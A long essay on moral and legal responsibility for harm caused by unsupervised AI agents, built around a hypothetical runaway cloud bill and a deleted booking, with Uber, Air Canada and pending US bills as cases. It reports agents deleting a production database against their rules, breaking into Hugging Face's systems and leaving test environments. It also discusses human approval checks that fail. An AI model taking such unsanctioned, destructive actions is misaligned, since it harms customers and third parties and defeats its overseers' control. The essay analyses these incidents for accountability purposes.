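The agent rented the machines and deleted the booking, but the harm also depended on the engineer's instruction, the lack of a spending cap and the way the developer built the agent. Causing a harm doesn't make someone guilty of it. For example, the other customer's name helped cause the lost booking, but that customer did nothing wrong.

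A person is to blame if they did something wrong and have no good excuse. The engineer may be to blame for the bill if they knew the account had no cap and left anyway. It is less clear that anyone is to blame for the booking.

Having to answer for a harm means owing an explanation to the people it affected. Baum and colleagues separate this from blame. The company could justify its conduct by showing that it did nothing wrong, or it could offer an excuse, which admits a mistake but explains why blame would be unfair. If it can do neither, it can admit the fault and apologise. On this account, people keep their right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decision. The company therefore owes the customer a reply even if the agent's log is no help. (The paper deals with one person supervising an agent, so applying it to a company goes a step further.)

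Paying is a separate matter, and largely a legal one. The cloud provider will charge the company whether or not anyone did wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that as machines learn to act for themselves, they will cause more and more harm for which nobody deserves the blame. Applied to the weekend run, the argument goes like this:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
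2. During the run, the engineer neither knew what the agent was doing nor controlled it.
3. The developer could not predict or control what the agent would do with this company's records.
4. The agent is not the kind of thing that can be to blame.
5. So nobody is to blame.

According to Matthias, the manufacturer of an ordinary machine tells the operator in the manual what the machine will do. This transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

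No manual can fully describe a machine that changes as it works. Matthias imagines a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Most of today's agents don't retrain themselves during a run, but they are still hard to predict because their actions depend on the files and messages they come across.

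Matthias also anticipated the background agent. He wrote that an autonomous agent acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may not learn of a fault until much later. He did not think constant supervision was the answer. One of his examples is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no specialist, which nobody would need if a specialist were there to check every diagnosis.

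Matthias's paper is about the people involved and does not argue for premise 4. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) partly rejects it, holding that agents which make their own decisions are responsible for their choices, though it gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility". Blaming the agent would do little for the customer in any case, because an agent can't compensate her and would lose nothing by apologizing.

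### Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

The premise about knowledge and control is the weakest. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of a crash, but we blame the driver for choosing to drink and then drive. Similarly, someone can be blamed for harm an agent causes because they chose to leave it unsupervised with those permissions.

This reply works well for the $9,000 bill. The engineer didn't need to foresee exactly how the agent would waste the money, because runaway cloud bills are a familiar hazard and a cap would have taken a few minutes to set. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, makes a similar point about the deletion at PocketOS. The agent broke its written rules but used only the access people had given it.

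Matthias allows for something like this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it had not properly advertised their dangers. He treats this as a different question, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. The booking company did have a safer alternative, which was the same agent with a spending cap.

The lost booking is harder to blame on anyone if the engineer took sensible precautions. Suppose the agent worked on a copy of the records, and the engineer checked the first 50 before leaving and compared a random sample with the originals before putting the new records into use. Only one pair of customers had the same name and date of birth, and the sample missed them. Leaving the agent alone was then reasonable, and Matthias's conclusion that nobody is to blame seems right.

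Baum and colleagues argue that someone must still answer for the harm. They call this "strict moral answerability", after strict offences in law, which require no intention or negligence. The philosopher Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and they have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener, a co-author of the paper, replies that the person had that opportunity earlier, when they could have taken precautions against that type of harm. The engineer could not have foreseen this particular merger, but could have guarded against lost bookings.

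The reply explains why the company, but not a stranger, owes the customer an explanation. It doesn't identify anyone to blame, and Baum and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Luck also complicates blaming someone for an earlier choice. Suppose two engineers leave the same agent running without a spending cap, and one comes back to a $40 bill and the other to a $9,000 bill. They seem equally to blame because they made the same choice, but probably only the one with the larger bill will be criticized. A company that wants fewer large bills should object to the missing cap in both cases.

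Cases where nobody is at fault are probably less common than Matthias's argument suggests. In most of the accidents described earlier, someone had given an agent far more access than it needed or left out a simple safeguard. But accidents with such obvious mistakes may be more likely to become public.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who deserves only part of it, or none. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

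One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and a newspaper soon blamed "human error" in a headline. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank and got it wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about the kind of blockage that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

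Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see that the machine had failed, and that investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the story became public. Operators may be most likely to be blamed when they could see that something was wrong and the story becomes public before the investigation. Elish studied a few famous accidents and how people perceived them, which doesn't show how often blame is misplaced.

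### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, it could not stop within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

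Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a video throughout. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a different phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had made that kind of attention less likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule in less than a year, yet supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage of drivers. The NTSB noted that research consistently finds people "very poor" at monitoring automation. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its drivers as contributing factors.

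Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Fortune (2019) reported that a prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in 2019, and that the company had settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". The defence argued that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was bound to happen once the company left one employee alone in the car.

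Elish, writing before the NTSB finished its investigation, presents the case as a possible moral crumple zone. The term fits only in part, because Vasquez had a working brake, a clear view and probably enough time, so the blame was not misplaced. But Uber had removed several safeguards and faced no criminal penalty. Baum and colleagues say that responsibility is "not a pie", meaning that one party's share does not shrink because another is also responsible, so Vasquez's guilt does not excuse Uber.

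Someone who approves an agent's actions has a similar job, because the company relies on them to catch the rare failure of a machine that usually works. The agent waits for an answer, which gives the approver a great advantage. But a one-line command may not show what it will delete, whereas anyone watching the road could have seen Herzberg under the streetlights. Vasquez could have done the whole job by putting the phone away, but an approver who faces hundreds of prompts a day can't study each one and get any other work done.

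A fair test of blame is whether a careful person with the same information, time and workload would probably have caught the error. An engineer who approves the deletion of a live database after a clear warning deserves blame, but blaming an engineer for harm from a set-up script whose contents the prompt didn't show makes them a crumple zone. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they saw, which suggests that many nominal approvers are closer to the second engineer's position than Vasquez was. Approvers who know they have stopped reading the prompts should still tell the company.

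### What each party could have done

This test also helps to divide responsibility among everyone else. Each party answers for the precautions it could reasonably have taken:

| Party | What it controls | What it could have done about the weekend run |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Defaults, warnings and stop controls | Warn that the agent could rent machines without limit, and provide a way to stop it remotely |
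| **Deployer** | Permissions, budgets and staffing | Cap the cloud account and assign someone to look in on Saturday |
| **Delegator** | The instruction and the check-ins | Tell the agent to list possible duplicates without deleting them |
| **Reviewer** | Tests of the finished work | Compare the number of bookings before and after the clean-up |

The booking company is both deployer and delegator here, and its engineer is also the reviewer. The engineer still isn't to blame for every failure. If the engineer had asked for a spending cap and a manager had refused, the manager would bear most of the blame for the bill.

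In Brinsa's example, several parties contribute to one harm. An employee asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint, expecting a draft reply. The company has connected the agent to its customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent sends private information, the employee's request is only a small part of the cause.

Baum and colleagues similarly distinguish between the person who sets the task and the provider of the agent. The person is responsible for poor instructions or careless inspection, and the provider is responsible if the product fails to follow sound instructions. Both can be fully responsible for the same harm, but the $9,000 has to be divided, so the company keeps whatever amount the developer pays.

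*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. That definition suits a manager who hands a project to a colleague, because the colleague can explain the result and face the consequences. The booking company can give an agent authority over its records, but the customer will still expect the company to explain what happened to her booking.

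Responsibility is harder to divide when agents delegate to one another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that responsibility then spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that make it hard to assign clearly, and leaves the problem open. Baum and colleagues do not address such cases.

### When the vendor makes unattended work the default

Anthropic has made it easier to start a task and walk away by making its automated action check the default in Claude Code. There is a good case that a developer who sets such a default takes on more responsibility, because many users will keep it and the developer knows far more than they do about how often the check fails. On Matthias's account of the operating manual, a manufacturer passes responsibility to the operator only for behaviour it has told the operator to expect.

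Anthropic has publicly defended the default on safety grounds, saying that the check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did and that users can still choose to approve high-stakes actions themselves. This defence is strong, because a developer that kept a weaker safeguard just so that a person had clicked "approve" would be building a moral crumple zone, in which that person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

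But the answer doesn't settle who is responsible when the check fails, and no vendor seems to have addressed that question publicly. It seems fair to hold the developer responsible for dangerous actions its check lets through, especially kinds it knew about and didn't warn of. The company should still be responsible for leaving its cloud account uncapped.

A developer is also more responsible if its advertising encourages people to stop watching while its instructions tell them to keep watching. Elish recounts that Elon Musk said in 2015 that Tesla's steering software was almost at the point where "you can take your hands off", while insisting that drivers remained responsible and had to keep their hands on the wheel.

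### Records that stand in for accountability

On Monday the booking company will have plenty of records, including the agent's log and the cloud provider's list of rented machines, but these may not help the customer. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents for information about such controls. Of these, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

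| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| A checkpoint before the action takes effect | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| A check independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Many of the documents mentioned human review or rollback without specifying when the review would happen or what the rollback could undo. Only one document clearly described a way to contest an action, and it was about AI design in general.

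Shi and DiFranzo argue that records can end up replacing accountability. A company with a complete log may look accountable even if nobody could have stopped the action and nobody can have it corrected. The user then has to find and prove the error, often too late to prevent the harm.

Shi and DiFranzo propose following one action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. In the lost-booking case, the log may show the deletion clearly. But the instruction to clean up the records didn't say whether the agent could delete bookings, and nothing paused the agent before the deletion. The customer may not even know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each important action a reference number, so that people outside the company can ask about it without seeing the whole log.

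The audit measures what documents describe, which may differ from what companies do. Researchers introducing a coding agent, for example, have little reason to explain a complaints procedure in their paper. The 17 other documents showed the same pattern, but they are a small group. Traces were clearly visible in nine, a checkpoint in one, recovery in none and a way to contest in one. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents rich in technical detail, and one person did most of the classification. They acknowledge these limits and say the counts can't show how common the controls are or whether the controls work.

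Their argument about records doesn't depend on the counts, though. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but the footage didn't prevent the crash because supervisors rarely watched it. Keeping more records can also do harm by exposing customers' data or putting staff under surveillance.

### Naming an owner for each agent

One way to connect records to a person is to name an owner for each agent. The owner receives the agent's alerts, answers questions about it and can stop it. Similarly, Shi and DiFranzo say that the record of an action should identify the role responsible for reviewing it. *Agents of Chaos* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, announced a standards initiative in February 2026 that prioritises agent identity and authorisation.

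*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that keep running after their owner has died, or whose owner hides behind anonymous companies. Someone may well be responsible, but the people harmed can't find them. Hugging Face had a milder version of this problem when, for about four days, it didn't know whose agents had broken into its systems.

No study seems to have measured whether naming an owner prevents harm or helps people notice it sooner. Naming one plausibly would, since everyone in a department can easily ignore an alert sent to all of them. A named owner who read the monthly bills might have stopped Amazon's failed project well before five months, but the project may already have had a named owner.

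Safety work can go undone even when a named person is responsible for it, as happened at Uber. Its self-driving division gave the duties of safety manager to its head of operations, who, according to the NTSB, lacked experience in safety management. The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

An owner therefore needs the authority to change an agent's permissions and stop its runs, enough time to supervise it, and a deputy for weekends and holidays. If the booking company names the engineer as owner of all three agents but lets only the finance director cap spending on the cloud account, the engineer will take the blame for the next $9,000 bill with no power to prevent it.

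## Who pays under the law

After the weekend run, the booking company has a $9,000 cloud bill and a customer has lost her booking. Who pays for each depends first on contracts, and then on the law of negligence, agency and product liability. Whether anyone was watching the agent matters a great deal in a negligence claim but very little in most other claims.

The customer has a fairly simple claim, because the company promised her a place and didn't provide one. In the United States and England, someone who breaks a contract usually owes compensation even if they took every reasonable precaution, so she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or even that an agent was involved. She could claim a refund and the extra cost of a similar booking elsewhere, unless the company's terms validly limit this.

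The company also has a contract with its cloud provider and will normally owe for machines rented with its own key. It can ask for a reduction, as the operator in the DN42 case did, but probably can't insist on one.

### Was it careless to leave the agent alone?

People harmed by a company they have no contract with usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm.

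One of the best-known American negligence cases happens to be about leaving something unattended. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man meant to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working day, and so had to bear part of the loss. Hand's test was that leaving out a precaution is careless when:

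B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. The earlier formula for when a run is worth attending, a < q × d × L, is the same test with a detection rate added, because an attendant prevents only the accidents they notice.

On the earlier figures, attending the run costs $150 and saves other people only $13.60 on average if the error would cost them $5,000, so leaving the agent alone is not careless. If the error would cost them $500,000, attending saves them $1,360 on average, so leaving the agent alone is careless. But if withholding the dangerous permission costs only $50, the better complaint is that the agent had the permission at all.

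Courts rarely do this calculation, and a jury may ask instead what a sensible company would have done. The company could argue that many others leave agents unsupervised, and that a leading coding agent now works without approval prompts by default. That would help its case but not settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, although most tugs had none, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

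A claimant who blames the lack of supervision also has to show that supervision would probably have prevented the harm. The company could argue that an engineer at the desk would probably have missed the error too, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the silent defects. That argument is weaker if the claimant can show that this error was obvious, and it fails if the claimant instead blames a missing limit on the agent. Telling the agent to list duplicates, and withholding permission to delete them, would have saved the booking whether or not anyone was awake.

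The harm must also have been foreseeable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, warned that courts may struggle with this when systems behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers could predict. But courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A company that lets an agent delete records can foresee losing some that it needs, even if nobody could have predicted which two customers' records the agent would merge.

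### Blaming the AI in court

California's AB 316 became law in October 2025 after a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars these defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

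TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared this would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. Legislators then added wording that protects arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the resulting prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The law may change little in practice. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant succeeding with the defence that an AI acted by itself. The law creates no new right to compensation, so a claimant must still prove negligence or another ground. In California, the booking company could not argue that the agent merged the customers by itself, but it could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the merger, or that the developer was at fault. The permitted argument about foreseeability can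 sound much like the forbidden one about autonomy, so courts will have to decide where one turns into the other.

The committee cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024, as an example of someone trying the defence. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, that a passenger could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required passengers to apply before the flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

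In June 2026 a German court likewise rejected Google's argument that users can check for themselves what its AI tells them. Both rulings make it harder for a company to leave checking to the public. For example, if the booking company's agent sent a customer a wrong price, pointing out that the website showed the right one would be a poor defence.

Both rulings have limited reach. The Canadian tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Both disputes were about what a system told people, not about what an unsupervised agent deleted, bought or broke into.

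### Contracts that no person read

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, and owes that person loyalty. Software can't agree to anything or owe anyone loyalty. The *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of case law that American courts often rely on, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

An employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work, however well it supervised the employee. This rule doesn't apply to software, because a program can't be careless in the legal sense. If a temporary worker sends one customer's private details to another, the victim only has to show that the worker was careless, but if an agent does it, the victim has to show that a person was careless, perhaps in how they set up the run. A company can therefore reduce its liability by replacing a worker with an agent that makes the same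 mistakes. Legislators or courts could remove this difference by holding an agent's actions to the same standard as an employee's.

In contract law, nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The weekend's machine rentals would therefore bind the company even though its staff were at home. The act also lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program undo the transaction in some cases, if the program gave no chance to correct the mistake. That could help the booking company's customers, but not the company when its own agent makes the mistake.

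The closest precedent for an expensive unattended transaction comes from Singapore. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left its market short of orders. A trading program belonging to B2C2 then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price, with no person involved in the trades. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed them. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal broke Quoine's contract with B2C2. A buyer or seller who knowingly exploits the other side's mistake can lose the deal. Programs had made the trades on both sides, so the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the code, and he had not set out to exploit a mistake.

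This reasoning fits a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but it fits an AI agent badly because nobody writes the agent's decisions in advance. Suppose the booking company's agent orders 5,000 of something instead of 50 at three in the morning, and the supplier's agent accepts. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts, and the engineer's instructions and the supplier's settings may not cover quantities. The company would have a much better chance of getting out of the contract if a person at the supplier had seen the order and realised it was a mistake.

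### Claims against the developer

The company might try to recover its $9,000 from the agent's developer, but its contract would probably limit the claim. Business software terms commonly disclaim responsibility for results and cap what the vendor owes, often at the fees paid over the previous year. If the company pays $100 a month and has such a cap, it could recover at most $1,200, even if the developer was plainly at fault. The cap doesn't bind the customer who lost her booking, since she never agreed to it.

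Product liability lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without having a contract with it. In the United States, they generally have to show that the product was badly made, badly designed or sold without adequate warnings. In design and warning cases, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, a test close to negligence. An AI agent's lack of a spending limit could count as a design defect if the developer could easily have provided one.

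But product liability usually covers injury and property damage, and the bill and the lost booking are purely financial losses. American courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, pending in the US Senate, would address that disagreement by applying product liability law to AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, it would let the federal and state attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective design and failure to warn.

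Blaming harm on a user who stopped watching is a poor defense for a developer that sold the product as something to leave running in the background, because the user was using it as intended. A warning to watch at all times might not be enough either. A developer whose own experiment found that people approve most dangerous commands has reason to expect its customers to do the same.

### Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, guarding against trusting it too much, and stopping it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary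 competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Cleaning up customer records isn't high-risk in this sense, but sorting job applications for the company normally would be. The Act requires oversight to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so it has no general ban on letting an agent sort applications overnight. A company could make a reasonable case for letting the agent rank applicants for a person to consider in the morning, but it would be harder to defend letting it send rejections that no one had reviewed.

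The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties don't themselves give anyone a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims depend on national law.

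The new Product Liability Directive provides compensation for damage caused by defective products, explicitly including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. The person harmed must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. If the developer's defect and the deployer's poor supervision both contributed, the developer still owes the victim the full amount and can try to recover part of it from the deployer. The developer cannot use its terms of service to avoid this liability.

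Only private individuals can claim under the directive, though, and only for injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Someone whose home agent deletes the family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them. The booking company cannot claim its $9,000. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the customer's lost booking, so the ordinary contract claim is still the better route for her.

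### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has argued that the threat of lawsuits will make AI safer than new rules would. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He objected to language that treats agents as independent actors, saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). Ferguson thinks existing law should be tried before Congress writes more. The FTC has reportedly opened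 an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that left their test environments.

The comparison with a tool works well when an agent does what someone asked, but nobody asked the agent at PocketOS to delete the database. When a tool does something its user didn't ask for, a court still has to determine whether the user used it carelessly or the maker built it badly.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, a commentator, infers that companies will need tamper-proof records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. The FTC has no such rule, but the advice is sound, because a company that can't show what limits it set will find it hard to prove that it took care. An FTC case may do little for the people harmed, because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's most direct way of getting refunds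 for consumers.

Existing law has a clearer gap for break-ins. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, generally requires a person to have intended the unauthorised access. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that this makes the law ill-suited to agents. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, there may be no human intention to prove. Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law". This probably overstates the gap for compensation, because Hugging Face could still try suing OpenAI for negligence, but it describes the problem under the hacking law fairly.

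Several proposals in Congress would change who is liable:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Agent Accountability Act** | Operators and developers | An agent hacks a system, and the operator knew it would act recklessly, or the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known it could hack |
| **CLAIM Act** | Developers | AI harms someone, even if the developer took reasonable care |
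| **AI LEAD Act** | Developers | A defective AI system causes harm |
| **SAFE AI Act (draft)** | Developers | A model takes unintended actions against third parties |

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which carries both criminal and civil penalties. 葉 (2026) sets out its tests for operators and developers in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with much of the Republican party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with three sponsors, one of them a Republican. In *The strongest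 AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count it among the strongest AI bills so far.

Congress could also weaken state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a clause overriding state AI laws. Such a clause might override California's AB 316, depending on its wording. The SAFE AI Act draft and its two main rivals would leave stronger state laws in place.

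Most of these proposals are aimed at developers, which makes sense for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, where a developer was running the agents. They suit the booking company's case less well, because the developer could not set a cap on the company's cloud account and may not have known that the account had none.

### Purchases nobody wanted

Agents that shop raise the same problem on a smaller scale. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Someone who gives an agent a card and asks it to buy a train ticket has probably authorised the purchase, even if the agent buys a ticket for the wrong day. If a thief steals the card details from the agent and uses them elsewhere, the $50 limit should apply.

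A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't as described. Neither ground applies when the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The buyer then depends on the shop's returns policy or a legal right to cancel. Consumers in the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but not hotel bookings or event tickets for a fixed date. Businesses have no such right, so the booking company would probably have to keep or resell its 5,000 unwanted items.

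Payment companies are developing ways to record what the buyer permitted. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, someone who won't be present for a purchase can sign a digital mandate beforehand that sets limits such as a maximum price. If the agent then pays $400 under a $200 mandate, the buyer has good evidence that it went too far. But a buyer who signed a mandate for just "a flight to Rome" has little basis for disputing the agent's choice. Even with this record, who bears the loss depends on the contracts between the buyer, the shop, the bank and the agent's provider.

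Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents that would have to operate like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the client's interests first. That duty would help against an agent that steers its user towards shops that pay its developer, but less against one that books the wrong day by mistake.

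A customer has even weaker grounds for recovering the money from a runaway cloud bill, because the provider supplied the machines and the agent used a valid key. A refund depends mostly on the provider's goodwill, as it did for Jason Lemkin at Replit. A small customer with one embarrassing story may do better than a large one that overspent for five months.

### Insurance

A company that can't rule out a large loss can try to insure against it. An ordinary liability policy mainly covers bodily injury and damage to physical property, so a leaked record or a lost booking is more likely to fall under professional or cyber cover. The $9,000 bill may fall under neither, because the company has harmed only itself and nobody attacked it.

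Insurers have also been limiting what they cover. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that adds one to the booking company's policy could refuse to pay if the company's AI agent injures or defames somebody, even though the policy would cover the same harm by an employee. But in 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover for failures of AI systems through insurers at Lloyd's of London.

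To price a policy, insurers need to know how often agents cause harm, but almost nobody counts the runs in which nothing goes wrong. Insurers can more easily check whether a company has a spending cap, separate backups and restricted keys. If they required these safeguards before selling a policy, they might prevent more losses than they paid for. A company should ask before an accident whether its policy covers what an agent does unsupervised, and get the answer in writing.

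### When careful supervision still fails

The hardest dispute is about who should pay when everyone took reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, the victim bears the loss in that case, while under strict liability, whoever ran or built the agent pays.

The usual argument for negligence liability is that it rewards good behaviour. The California Senate Rules Committee, for example, says it motivates companies to test and monitor their systems. A company that must pay only if it was careless has a reason to be careful, and it can still use agents for work in which some accidents are unavoidable.

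But people miss many errors even when they try to catch them, so a lot of harm can remain after reasonable care. In the earlier example with a possible loss of $500,000, attending the run lowers the expected loss from $10,000 to $8,640. If the agent needs the dangerous permission to do its job and attending is the only precaution available, the company can satisfy the negligence rule by spending $150 and leave other people with an expected loss of $8,640.

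A negligence rule can also encourage too many runs. Suppose each run is worth $60 to the company and has a 2% chance of costing an outsider $5,000, an average loss of $100. Suppose also that no precaution is worth its price. The company will keep going under negligence because it hasn't been careless and so owes nothing. Under strict liability it would expect to pay the $100, so it would stop or look for a safer method. If each run were worth $300, it would carry on and compensate anyone harmed, which seems better than stopping.

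There are also good arguments against strict liability. A developer that must pay for everything its agents do would have to charge careful customers for the accidents of careless ones. Some customers might also set fewer limits on the agents if they knew the developer would pay. Courts can partly address this by reducing compensation for claimants who were careless themselves, but then they must again decide who was careful. Strict liability also doesn't help victims if the liable party has no money. A small company that owes $500,000 it can't pay will go bankrupt, and its victims will get little.

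American courts impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people are careful. Tidying customer records is neither that dangerous nor that unusual. Testing an agent's ability to break into computers comes much closer to qualifying, especially when the developer has switched off the agent's usual safeguards.

Strict liability seems fairest where the victim had no say in the risk and couldn't have protected themselves. In a case like Hugging Face's, the developer should pay, because it ran the agents and was the only party that could have contained them. When a company connects an agent to its own systems and the agent harms an outsider, the company should pay first, since it chose the permissions and gained from the work. It could then recover some of the money from the developer if the agent was defective.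 Lawmakers could also require insurance for risky work, as they do for cars, so that there is money to pay victims. The $9,000 bill is different because the booking company chose that risk itself. A negligence rule that leaves the company with most of the cost gives it a good reason to set the cap.
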